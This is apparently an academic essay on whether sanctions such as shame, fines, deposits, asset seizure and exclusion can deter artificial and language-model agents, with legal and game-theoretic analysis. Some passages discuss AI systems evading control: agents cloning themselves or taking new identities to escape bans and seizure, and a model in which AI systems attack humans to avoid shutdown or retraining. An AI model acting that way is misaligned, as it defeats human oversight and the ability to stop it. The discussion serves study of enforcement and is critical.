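A language model agent meets the condition of foresight more easily. If its prompt includes a rule that members who do not share lose access for 14 days, the model can apply the rule to a new case and describe what would follow. It can do the same for pain, shame and guilt, because people wrote most of the text it learned from. It can also connect a sanction with its own act if the text it is working from includes a record of that act.

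It is hard to establish whether a sanction is bad for an artificial agent. An agent may write "I am deeply ashamed" because people write that in such situations, so the sentence does not show that avoiding shame affected its choices. A threat of pain might also change the choices of a model that feels nothing, because people in human writing often give in to threats and the model may have learned that pattern in training. Experiments can measure how strong this effect is by telling a model that one of its options will cause it pain.

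People disagree about whether some AI systems have feelings. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems are not conscious and have no interests or well-being. Whether a threat of pain deters a system depends on how the system chooses, not on whether it has feelings. The threat would deter a system that avoided every option labelled as painful, even if it felt nothing, but not one that felt pain and ignored it when choosing. Whether a system has feelings matters more for other questions, such as whether punishment would wrong it.

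Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues claim that sanctions based on pain and embarrassment do not carry over to artificial agents. They were writing about programs for which a penalty had no meaning until a programmer gave it one. Language models may be a partial exception, because training on human text may have given words like "pain" and "embarrassment" some influence that nobody intended. But an enforcer cannot assume that influence from a model's fluent talk about feelings, and it may differ between models or disappear when the prompt changes.

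### Building in an aversion to disapproval

If sanctions fail because agents have no feelings, designers could build in a substitute. Von Scheve and colleagues proposed this in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (AISB, 2005). They define emotions by their function, as organised responses that prepare and motivate an individual to cope with the demands of its environment. A program can have an equivalent of shame under this definition without experiencing anything.

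Von Scheve and colleagues draw on Jon Elster to explain how people enforce norms. When someone imposes a material penalty, the offender also reads it as contempt and feels shame. How much the punisher was willing to give up to impose the penalty matters most, because it shows how strongly the punisher disapproves. People anticipate the shame and comply to avoid it. Von Scheve and colleagues think such emotional sanctions may in many situations be more efficient than penalties that take away resources.

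Suppose a member of the file-sharing network gives up bandwidth worth five downloads to slow down a non-sharer, and the non-sharer loses two. On Elster's account, a human non-sharer would feel the other member's loss of five more than his own loss of two, because it shows what that member thinks of him. A program that counts only its own downloads would register just the loss of two, so making a large sacrifice to show disapproval is a poor way to deter it.

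To change this, von Scheve and colleagues would give each agent an emotion model alongside its conventional, utility-based model and link the two wherever emotions are meant to affect choices. The designer must decide explicitly what belongs in the emotion model. Such an agent could meet all four conditions for shame: it could expect contempt if it does not share, count that contempt as a loss, connect it with its own conduct, and remember the loss.

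But compliance then depends on the designer. The paper is motivated by the concern that autonomous systems might generate goals that conflict with those of their designers or users, and it recommends norms that emerge from the agents' interactions without coercion by the designer. Even if norms emerge this way, a designer still has to build in the capacity for shame. In an open system, agents may have different designers. If one designer sets the penalty for contempt at 40 downloads, a 0.25 chance of contempt is just enough to make the agent share. Another can set the penalty at 4 or leave it out, and designers with the most to gain from not sharing probably will.

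The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives designers a reason to make robots respond to criticism and blame. The essay argues that robots cannot succeed in human social situations by following static rules, and that even a grocery self-checkout involves a human overseer. Robots that learn how to behave among people could be built to respond to blame without any capacity for pain. Designers plausibly have this incentive when customers would return a robot that ignored their complaints, but not when an agent only exchanges files with other programs. Criticism can also correct a robot that misunderstood a norm without deterring one that understands the norm and gains by breaking it.

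### The aims of punishment without feeling

Punishment has aims besides deterrence. Abbott and Sarch start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, under which punishment must involve pain "or other consequences normally considered unpleasant", respond to an offence against legal rules, and fall on an actual or supposed offender. Human beings other than the offender must administer it under the authority of the legal system. The consequences need only be normally considered unpleasant, even if this offender does not feel them that way, so the definition does not obviously exclude machines. It does exclude an automatic cutoff in a file-sharing network, which no court has ordered and no human being administers. Such a cutoff is still a sanction and can serve some of the same aims.

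Incapacitation carries over best, because it does not require the offender to meet any of the four conditions. A prisoner cannot burgle houses while locked up, whether or not he minds prison. Nardin and colleagues give the example of an authority suspending an energy broker's trading account. Abbott and Sarch mention destroying an AI system, which Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, call the "robot death penalty". The main difficulty is that software can exist in many copies. Destroying one copy does not stop another on a different computer, and the operator can restore the destroyed copy from a backup.

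Reform is also still possible. Reforming a person means improving their conduct or character, for instance through training, while reforming a program means repairing or retraining it, which requires someone who knows what to change and has access to it. A court can't easily get the same result by giving the machine an order. Lemley and Casey observe that courts are used to ordering people and companies to do things or stop doing them, with a penalty for contempt of court if they refuse. Ordering a robot not to do something will often be difficult, and ordering it to act may be harder still. The penalty for contempt is itself a deterrent, so it has the same problem as other deterrents. Abbott and Sarch consider programming an AI system to follow court orders or to adapt after a conviction, but suspect that programming it to obey the law from the start would be more effective.

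Abbott and Sarch separate punishment's deterrent effect on the offender from its effect on others. They concede that AI systems, as people now operate and envision them, will probably not respond to punishment, though responsive ones are possible in theory. Punishing one system would presumably not deter other systems either, but it could deter people. If a court destroys a profitable program, its developers, owners and users lose money, and others may take more care. Jeremy Bentham thought it useless to punish children and the insane because threats cannot influence them. Hart similarly replied that punishing them might still make other people more law-abiding.

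Punishing a machine may have some benefit because its owner, unlike the machine, can fear the punishment and weigh its consequences. But destroying a program will not deter its owner much if the owner earned little from it or can replace it within an hour.

Retribution, which aims to give culpable offenders what they deserve, is the purpose of punishment that suits artificial agents least. On some versions, what offenders deserve is suffering in proportion to their guilt. Abbott and Sarch discuss the objection that an AI system lacks the mental states and the capacity for deliberation that culpability requires. One of their answers is that company law lets courts attribute an employee's intentions to a corporation, and courts might likewise attribute a developer's or user's intentions to an AI system. This could make a conviction legally possible, but it would not make the program able to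 suffer. A court could still calculate a penalty in proportion to the harm, because that calculation does not depend on whether the offender can deserve punishment. In an example from Nardin and colleagues, a blackout's damage to consumers determines the energy provider's penalty.

Public condemnation of a machine still has a use because its audience is human. Abbott and Sarch cite Christina Mulligan, who argues that revenge against robots may be necessary to give their victims psychological satisfaction. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, that found a desire to punish automated agents even though participants did not attribute mental states to them.

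Nardin and colleagues report experiments in which the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith found that people say they favour deterrence when they think about making laws, but choose sentences mainly for retribution. If people judge machines in the same way, their wish to punish a machine is weak evidence that punishment would change its behaviour.

Abbott and Sarch also list objections to condemning machines. Satisfying a demand for revenge does not make it just. Harsh treatment of robots might spill over into how people treat each other. Convicting an AI system could also imply that it is an actor equal to a human, with matching rights. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy sees no reason to withhold criminal liability from an AI system that meets every element of an offence. Abbott and Sarch accept that there is a coherent case for punishing AI systems but conclude that punishment is not justified,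 because modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

### Statelessness and enforcement by the platform

Many language model agents are stateless, which means they keep no memory from one session to the next unless someone stores it and supplies it again. An agent that loses its privileges in one session may have no record of the loss in the next. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) argues that this undermines sanctions that rely on an agent learning to behave better. He discusses a shared knowledge base whose entries agents write, review and dispute, and concludes that its sanctions must work as access controls that the system itself enforces.

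In his protocol, an agent has a fixed identifier (the key it logs in with), a set of roles, a reputation score and a history that includes past sanctions. The identifier and the record persist even if the program keeps no memory or the operator replaces it with another model. The platform therefore attaches the sanction to the record and blocks the agent from using any privilege it has lost.

An agent with no memory cannot learn from its last sanction, but a threat in its current prompt can still deter it if its objective extends beyond the session. Suppose the operator of a file-sharing agent tells it to fetch as many files as possible today. The threat of a cutoff tomorrow for not sharing gives it no reason to share, because the cutoff would not reduce today's total. If the operator also tells it to keep the account in good standing, the same threat gives it a reason to share, even though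 it will not remember its decision when the cutoff begins.

Johnson lets agents and their operators look up the rules and current sanctions, and holds them responsible for doing so. An agent that checks can foresee the sanctions for breaking a rule, but this arrangement does not ensure that an agent will check or that it has an objective the sanctions would hinder.

His penalties rise in steps from warnings to bans. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system, count for more than faulty content. The period over which violations add up is meant to be long enough that occasional errors do not lead to the next step. The table shows why some steps rely more on the agent than others.

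| Step | For an agent that anticipates sanctions | For a stateless agent that does not check its status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sign that restrictions will follow | No effect, unless its operator reads it |
| Rate limit | Fewer chances to contribute | It can still do harm, but more slowly |
| Suspension of privileges | Loss of a role it may need, such as reviewing | It cannot use the suspended privilege |
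| Ban | Loss of all participation | It cannot take part under that identifier |

Johnson describes this as a combination of deterrence and containment. Agents with memory and attentive operators can anticipate sanctions and change their behavior. For the rest, restrictions limit the damage they can do, which is a form of incapacitation. A warning can only deter or guide, while a ban removes the agent's access whether or not it understands why. Johnson also notes that losing an identity has few social consequences for an agent, so a ban may not be enough if the operator can register another identity.

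The protocol treats broken agents separately. An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random because of a software fault is not choosing to break a rule, so no threat will improve it. Johnson proposes to identify such agents by their pattern of errors. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias related to the quality of the entries suggests hostile intent. The platform quarantines a malfunctioning agent, giving its votes less weight and putting its contributions in a low-priority queue, but does not move it up the ladder of sanctions. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. The distinction seems sensible, though a hostile agent could try to pass for a broken one by adding random errors.

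At the higher steps the platform also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and start it again. This gets around the agent's lack of memory, because the operator has a memory and can expect a sanction, connect it with the agent's conduct and still be there when the platform imposes it. But this works only if the operator reads the notice and cares about losing access, and an operator who runs hundreds of cheap agents may do neither.

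Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven behavioural types. Under moderate adversity, its precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) was 0.826, against 0.791 for a simple majority vote. Under greater stress, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Hiding votes until all reviewers had voted contributed most to the improvement, and weighting votes by reputation also helped. The simulation never used the ladder of sanctions, so these gains are not evidence for it. The case for containment is still fairly strong without a simulation, because a platform that refuses a request stops it regardless of what the agent remembers. The deterrent effect is more doubtful, because it depends on how many agents and operators check their status and change their behaviour in response.

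## When a fine can influence an artificial agent

Unlike a blow or a reproach, a fine can influence something that has no feelings. A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, but it may change its conduct because it had other uses for the money. A program can respond in the same way if its objective gives weight to money and there is an account from which someone can take it. The claim that artificial agents "usually do not care for money" therefore allows for exceptions, which a designer can create.

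### One fine and three agents

Suppose that members of the file-sharing network pay for bandwidth in credits, which their operators can buy with ordinary money. An agent that does not share gains 10 downloads a week. The network detects it with probability 0.25 and then takes 50 credits, so the expected fine is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 credits. That looks like more than the gain of 10, but one number is in credits and the other in downloads. Let *w* be the number of downloads the agent would give up to keep one credit. By the deterrence condition, the agent shares when

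0.25 × 50 × *w* ≥ 10

which means that *w* has to be at least 0.8.

If the agent's objective counts only downloads, and it never pays for anything itself, *w* is zero and no fine deters it. This is true even if the agent has an account in its own name, because nothing it is trying to do depends on the balance.

A fine can influence an agent that buys its bandwidth from a budget, because the agent uses credits to get downloads. If one credit buys one download and the agent spends everything it has, *w* is 1 and the expected loss of 12.5 downloads is enough to make it share. If a download costs two credits, *w* falls to 0.5 and the expected loss to 6.25, so the network would have to raise the fine to 80 to make the agent share. The fine's effect also depends heavily on whether the agent has credits left over. The table assumes that a credit buys one download, that the account holds at least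 50 credits, and that the agent has no use for credits it does not spend.

| Credits the agent would not have spent | Downloads lost to a fine of 50 | Expected loss | Does it share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 | No |
| 30 | 20 | 5 | No |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | Yes, but only just |
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | Yes |

A generous budget thus protects an agent from the fine. An almost empty account does too, as it did for merchants without funds in NetBill. Lawyers call a person in this position judgment-proof. An agent with 20 credits risks losing at most 0.25 × 20 = 5 downloads, however much it needs its credits.

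In many cases the operator pays the fine. The agent's own *w* is then zero, so the fine can influence the agent only through a human being. Suppose an operator values each download at one credit. Not sharing brings her 10 credits a week and costs her 12.5 in fines on average, so she would gain 2.5 credits a week if the agent shared. But if a programmer charges 100 credits to change the agent, she needs 40 weeks to recover the expense. If she plans to retire the agent sooner, she will keep paying the fines. Another operator, who values each download at two credits, gains 20 a week from not sharing and will treat the fines as a cost of doing business. Until an operator changes or withdraws the agent, it violates the norm as often as before. For a language model agent, the change may require only a sentence in the prompt, although somebody still has to check that the agent follows it.

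### How agent designs have used fines

Someone also has to collect the fine, and the violator can refuse to pay. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, call paying a fine an active sanction because the violator must carry it out. They distinguish this from a passive sanction, which the enforcer has the authority to carry out, such as lowering the violator's reputation.

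Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and drops until somebody accepts it. If nobody has accepted after a set time, the auctioneer has a few seconds to announce a lower price. An auctioneer that fails must pay a fine by a deadline. Meanwhile, the auction system may announce a price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. The system records the violation as "extinguished" if the auctioneer pays and "irrecoverable" if it doesn't. The example has no further penalty for an unpaid fine. Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where the chain of violations and sanctions should end, and mention expulsion as a final step.

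An auctioneer program that gave no weight to money would ignore this fine, but the auction would continue because the system can announce the price without the auctioneer. Fornara and Colombetti think a designer can deter violations with sanctions that cause the violator a loss, even without knowing its utility function, the numerical form of its objective. This seems too optimistic for fines, since a designer who does not know the objective does not know *w*.

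*Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, uses simulations to test a design in which agents cannot refuse to pay a fine. The institution that hosts the contracts can take fines from a deposit that agents make on entry. It also detects every violation, at no cost. It does not know the agents' attitudes to risk or how willing they are to keep an obligation at their own expense, so it has to find the right size of fine by trial and error.

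Each simulation had 10,000 agents and 1,000 time steps. Fulfilling an obligation cost an agent 10 and brought its partner 12. All fines started at zero. After each step, the institution raised the fine for an obligation by 0.1 if too many agents had violated it, and otherwise lowered it by 0.01. The tolerated number depended on how many agents had faced the obligation, but never exceeded 10% of all agents. The fines rose and then settled in every combination of contract and agent reasoning that the paper reports.

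In one of these contracts, agents at first broke the opening obligation because they foresaw that their partners would break the next one and give them nothing in return. The contract also required anyone who broke an obligation to make amends. Once the fines for refusing to make amends were high enough, fines on the original obligations became unnecessary.

Fines also discourage agents from signing contracts. In the simulation, an agent with risk tolerance *R* (a number from 0 up to 1) signs only if the highest fine it could face is at most 10 × *R* / (1 − *R*). An agent with social awareness *S*, on the same scale, keeps an obligation unless breaking it would leave the agent better off by more than 10 × *S* / (1 − *S*). Both traits are spread evenly over the population. If a contract has a single obligation, and agents compare only the cost of keeping it, 10, with the fine, half of them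 would break it when there is no fine. Reducing that share to a tenth requires a fine of about 8.9, which would lead 47% of the agents to refuse to sign.

This simulation measures costs, benefits and fines in the same currency, so it does not test what happens when agents give money little or no weight. Its formulas suggest that if half of the agents ignored fines and always broke the obligation, violations would exceed the tolerated number at every step, and the fine would reach 100 after 1,000 steps. Fewer than a tenth of the agents that respond to fines would still be willing to sign, while those that ignore fines would behave as before.

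### Deposits

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) find a Roman law precedent for deposits. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business on the owner's behalf, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. In the paper's modern version, an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. A registrar could also demand a stake that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules.

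A deposit ensures there is something to take, but not that the agent values it. In the file-sharing network, an agent with a *w* of 1 would need at least 40 credits on deposit for the fine to deter it. If the agent gets those credits back when it leaves and has a use for them then, it has a reason to protect them. If they go back to the operator, only the operator has something to lose. Insurance can weaken the effect further, because if the insurer pays the fine, the insured loses nothing, except perhaps through a higher premium.

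Honest agents may be unable to afford the deposit. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira point out that higher fines require larger financial guarantees, which some agents will not be able to provide. A newcomer with 15 credits could not join the network even if it intended to share, while a rich operator who intended to cheat could join.

The Roman arrangement also protected the owner, and an operator could use a modern one to limit her own liability. Suppose an operator values each download at one credit, puts 20 credits into her agent's fund, and refills it after every fine. If she is liable only up to the value of the fund, she loses 0.25 × 20 = 5 credits a week on average and gains 10. If the agent does damage worth 500 credits, the victim can collect only 20. The fund therefore has to be large enough to cover the harm the agent could do, or the operator has to remain liable for the rest.

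### Arresting an agent like a ship

Sometimes there may be no operator to pursue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Ships can do great damage far from home, and their owners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. A claimant can therefore sue the ship itself, in what is called an action *in rem*. The authorities arrest the ship, and if the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, a court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

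Arresting a ship gives the claimant a chance of payment and the owner a reason to come forward. It does not deter the ship, which makes no decisions, so the procedure's long use at sea is no evidence that seizing a program's money would change its behavior. The agent in the example might still respond, because it can't pay for its servers without capital. If it plans ahead and its objective extends beyond the next server bill, it gives money a high weight. Even if the threat of seizure doesn't influence the agent, the seizure itself may stop it from running.

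Carrying out the seizure would be harder than arresting a ship, which is a single large object that must eventually enter a port. An agent can run on several computers and move its money quickly, so the court would need the help of a bank or a hosting company. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also clone itself and obtain new credentials. Part of their answer is a register in which each entry gives an agent the right to do business. A court could then seize the entry as well as the money.

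### Property and contract rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that some AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already can. They mean future systems that match or exceed humans at most valuable work, carry out long-term plans, and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. Under existing law, such a system would belong to the company that made it, which would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that foresees this expects to lose everything however it behaves, so threatening it with damages or criminal penalties adds no deterrent.

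The argument rests on a game between two players, humans and AI systems, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If both refrain, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did. A contract not to attack would not help, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

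Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Because the system now has something to lose, the law could attach duties to its rights, such as a duty not to use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people.

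These figures treat an exchange in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and reply that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That is true only when the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. A 0.1% risk that somebody will replace the system before each new exchange has the same effect. The argument could hold with larger gains from trade, but only for a system that expects to keep trading for a long time. Salib and Goldstein also accept that a player who expects an attack does best to attack, even when trade is possible. They hope that legal rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

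One objection is that a wealthy AI system could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein argue that even a quite powerful system would gain more from trade than from war, because war would destroy resources while trade creates them. They concede that this argument fails for a system that could win with almost no losses, or that had no use for human labour.

The rights would also make AI systems harder to stop. Salib and Goldstein include the right to sue over deliberate destruction, because an owner who could delete the system at will could dictate the terms of every bargain. But shutting down a program works whatever its objective is, whereas a fine works only if money matters to that objective. A government that granted these rights would give up some of its power to shut systems down, which is the more dependable measure, to make fines possible. That would be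 a bad trade when the agent has a narrow task. An agent whose objective is to finish a report by Friday has no use for money after that, even if the law lets it own some.

### Who is liable in late 2026

Salib and Goldstein write in their June 2026 article that AI systems have neither rights nor duties under existing law, however capable they are. A fine for an agent's actions therefore falls on a person or a company.

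Some American legislators want to keep this from changing. In January 2026, Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard proposed a bill that would rule out legal personhood for AI. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he wants to prevent companies from blaming the technology, for instance after a self-driving car crash, and lawmakers have passed or proposed similar legislation in Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, a 2025 Ohio bill would also forbid AI systems to own property or manage bank accounts, and would hold their human owners or developers responsible for any harm. Rules like Ohio's would exclude the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose and any fund that belonged to the agent itself, but would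 presumably still allow an operator to put down a deposit in her own name.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that holding owners responsible is enough. An owner may argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. A statute can make him liable anyway, but that doesn't help if he has died or nobody can identify him.

Even when everyone involved is known, the fine has to reach somebody who can change the agent. The European Union's AI Act divides its duties among the companies that supply a model, those that build a system on it, and those that deploy the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the existing gaps in what these companies know. The company that deploys an agent may see what goes wrong without being able to alter the model, while the model's supplier may never learn of the problem. Most of the Act's substantive obligations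 apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, which many agents are not. The EU has postponed those obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

New York has combined fines with penalties that act on the program itself. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that, from 1 January 2027, bans companion chatbots from certain behaviour towards children, such as claiming to be a real person. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, and courts can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data and any models trained on it. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties. A developer with enough revenue might pay the fines and leave the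 chatbot unchanged, but a shutdown would end the violations.

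## Why exclusion can deter agents that need one another

A fine can influence only an agent that values money. Exclusion instead takes away help the agent was using to reach its objective. How much the agent loses depends on how much help it needs and whether it can get the same help elsewhere.

### What it means to depend on another agent

In the early 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and others in Rome developed a theory of why autonomous agents deal with each other at all. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, restate the central definition, which they had published with Castelfranchi a year earlier. An agent *x* depends on an agent *y* for an action *a* if

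- *x* has a goal *p*,
- *x* cannot perform *a*,
- *y* can perform *a*, and
- *p* will come about if *y* performs *a*.

In their example, the email server at a research centre is down. John wants to send a message but can't reset the server. Carol can, so John depends on her.

The definition doesn't refer to feelings. If Carol refuses, the message doesn't go out, whether John is a person who resents the refusal or a program that doesn't. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call dependence an objective relation because it exists whether or not the agents know of it. They also say that Carol has power over John in such a case. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, had argued that one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it.

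Carol can influence John by threatening to refuse him help only if he knows that he needs her, though her refusal can hurt him even if he doesn't. Miceli and Cesta show what else influence requires with an example in which Carol also needs John, for a translation into ancient Greek. To get her to reset the server, John has to make her believe that she needs him and that he will translate only if she resets it. The two tasks are otherwise unrelated, and John links them by promising the translation in return or threatening to withhold it. Members of a file-sharing network create the same kind of link when they announce that they will refuse requests from agents that do not share.

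*DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) describes a simulated laboratory of five researchers, which shows how much the threat of exclusion depends on who needs whom. An expert in telecommunications has to review a paper on signal processing, and an expert in signal processing has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do the other's review but not their own. Sichman calls this reciprocal dependence, and it lets each threaten to withhold help from the other. A third researcher wants to write an article on multiagent systems but can't use the typesetting language LaTeX. Three colleagues can, so he loses the article only if all three refuse to help. The telecommunications expert must also review a paper on software engineering, which nobody in the laboratory can do, so expelling him would make no difference to that review.

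*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) applies the theory to people and artificial agents together. The typesetting case is an example of what the paper calls OR-dependence, in which any one of several agents can provide what is needed. The paper also counts an agent as dependent when it could manage alone but less conveniently, in which case exclusion only inconveniences it.

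A designer can make agents depend on one another even when their goals don't require it. In the network that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues designed, an agent can reach a partner only through a chain of other agents, each of which has to grant access to the next. A violator's neighbours can therefore cut it off from a partner that would still deal with it.

Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, describes the agents for which norms are necessary as autonomous but not self-sufficient. Her agents decide for themselves whether membership of a society is important for their goals, and one that finds it unimportant has no reason to fear expulsion. According to *Dependence in games and dependence games*, dependence theory has no unified form, but its versions share the aim of describing who needs whom. We have to quantify that need to find out whether it is large enough to deter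 a violation.

### The exclusion condition

Suppose two members of the file-sharing network each hold files the other wants, and each decides in every round whether to upload. If both upload, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one uploads, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Like each of the two machine gunners, each member does better in that round by letting its partner down, whatever the partner does.

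When the game repeats, an agent can also lose its payoffs from later rounds. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. An agent may have a low *d* because its objective favours quick results, or because its operator may switch it off. If it has an even chance of not existing in the next round, *d* can be at most 0.5.

Let every member notice a violation at once and refuse to deal with the violator for ever. From then on the violator gets *u* in each round, which is its outside option, the payoff it can still obtain without the group. An agent that always uploads, to partners that do the same, can expect

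3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

while an agent that violates the norm now gets 5 once and *u* ever after:

5 + *ud* + *ud*² + … = 5 + *ud* / (1 − *d*)

Setting the first sum at least equal to the second and multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − *d*(5 − *u*). So the violation does not pay when

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − *u*)

| Payoff per round after exclusion (*u*) | Smallest *d* at which exclusion deters |
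|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 |

An agent with nowhere else to go complies even if it gives the next round less than half the weight of this one. If a rival network offers it 2 a round, it complies only if it gives the next round considerably more weight. At *u* = 3 the rival network is as good as this one, so exclusion never deters an agent whose *d* is below 1.

The row for *u* = 1 also describes ordinary retaliation, in which the others go on playing with the violator but never upload to it again. Exclusion is the stronger threat only if it leaves the violator with less than 1 a round. But exclusion also lets agents punish a violator without breaking the norm themselves, since they only refuse to deal with it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues recall that in early simulations of the repeated game, agents could not avoid each other, so they could punish a partner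 that stopped cooperating only by ceasing to cooperate too. That broke the norm they were enforcing and could start a spiral of retaliation.

In terms of the deterrence condition *p* × *L* ≥ *g*, the gain *g* from one violation is 5 − 3 = 2, and the loss is

*L* = *d*(3 − *u*) / (1 − *d*)

At *d* = 0.9 and *u* = 0, *L* is 27, so the others need to detect a violation only about 7% of the time for the expected loss to match the gain of 2. Exclusion can be so powerful because the violator gains in one round and loses in all the later ones. But if *u* is 2, the same agent loses only 9, and the others must detect a violation 22% of the time.

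The group's own members can raise *u*. If the excluded agent needs only one partner per round and a single member keeps uploading to it, it still gets 3 as long as it uploads in return, even if every other member refuses.

### New identities

So far the violator has had one identity, which everybody recognises. Suppose instead that it can get a new one by giving up *c* units of payoff, and that the others treat a newcomer as well as an old member. The agent violates the norm, loses its identity, gives up *c* at the start of the next round and carries on under a new identity. Its loss can't exceed *d* × *c*, however bad permanent exclusion would have been.

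With *d* = 0.9, *u* = 0 and *c* = 1, the loss drops from 27 to 0.9. This is less than the gain of 2 from violating the norm, so exclusion no longer deters. The agent does best by violating the norm in every round. It gets 5 in the first round and 5 − 1 = 4 in each later round, for a total value of 41, while an agent that always complies gets 30. To deter the agent, taking a new identity would have to reduce its payoff by at least 2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.22.

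People can change their names too, but their biometric features and social relationships are hard to replace. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction" and argue that it largely disappears for agents that can copy themselves. They compare such agents to phoenix companies, which escape their liabilities by closing and starting again under another name.

Copying undermines enforcement more than a change of name does because a copy starts with all the original's abilities. A banned human trader who changes her name has to persuade new customers that she is competent, while a copied program has the same skills and data within minutes. The program's operator can make the copy before the violation, or restart the program from a saved state that contains no trace of the ban. If the program's objective is to get files for the operator, any copy can meet it. An agent that counts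 only its own downloads would still lose by being excluded, but the operator would not, and can instead choose an agent whose objective any copy can meet.

Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that failures of accountability online usually come from disposable identities rather than from anonymity itself. The file-sharing network can exclude an agent without identifying who runs it, as long as it can recognize the same agent when it tries to rejoin.

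One answer is to distrust all newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with an established good reputation. In our example, a newcomer might have to upload in its first round while its partner does not, and so get 0 instead of the 3 an old member would get. A violator that takes a new identity then loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than it gained, even if the identity is free. But every honest newcomer also loses 3, while its partner gains only 2, so the pair is worse off by 1 each time an agent joins.

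Friedman and Resnick proved that, under fairly general conditions, no equilibrium of their game sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. In the game, a large number of players meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. Welcoming newcomers and punishing only those who misbehave would be nicer, but it cannot sustain much more cooperation. The result is about rational players and not people in particular, so it should apply at least as well to programs that calculate their gains.

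An operator can also hold many identities at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer systems that protect themselves by spreading a task over several members, assuming that most are honest. If one party can pose as many members, it may control a substantial part of the system. Exclusion by vote has the same weakness. In a network of 100 honest members, an operator who registers 101 agents can block any motion to expel one of them and can also expel honest members. Her agents can vouch for each other too, so reputation gives no protection unless the network can identify which endorsements are independent.

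Douceur showed that attacks using false identities are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Designers of a network without one can make false identities harder to create, but they should not expect to rule them out.

### Whether the group will carry out the threat

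Refusing to deal with an agent also harms those who refuse. If the file-sharing network has a million members, the others will hardly miss one of them, unless that member is the only one with a rare collection of files. Excluding it would then deprive everyone of those files, and the violator can point this out. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) tell a story about a tribe that hunts together. A man who stayed at home promises to join the next hunt and reminds the others that each of them will have less meat if they drive him out, but to his astonishment they expel him at once.

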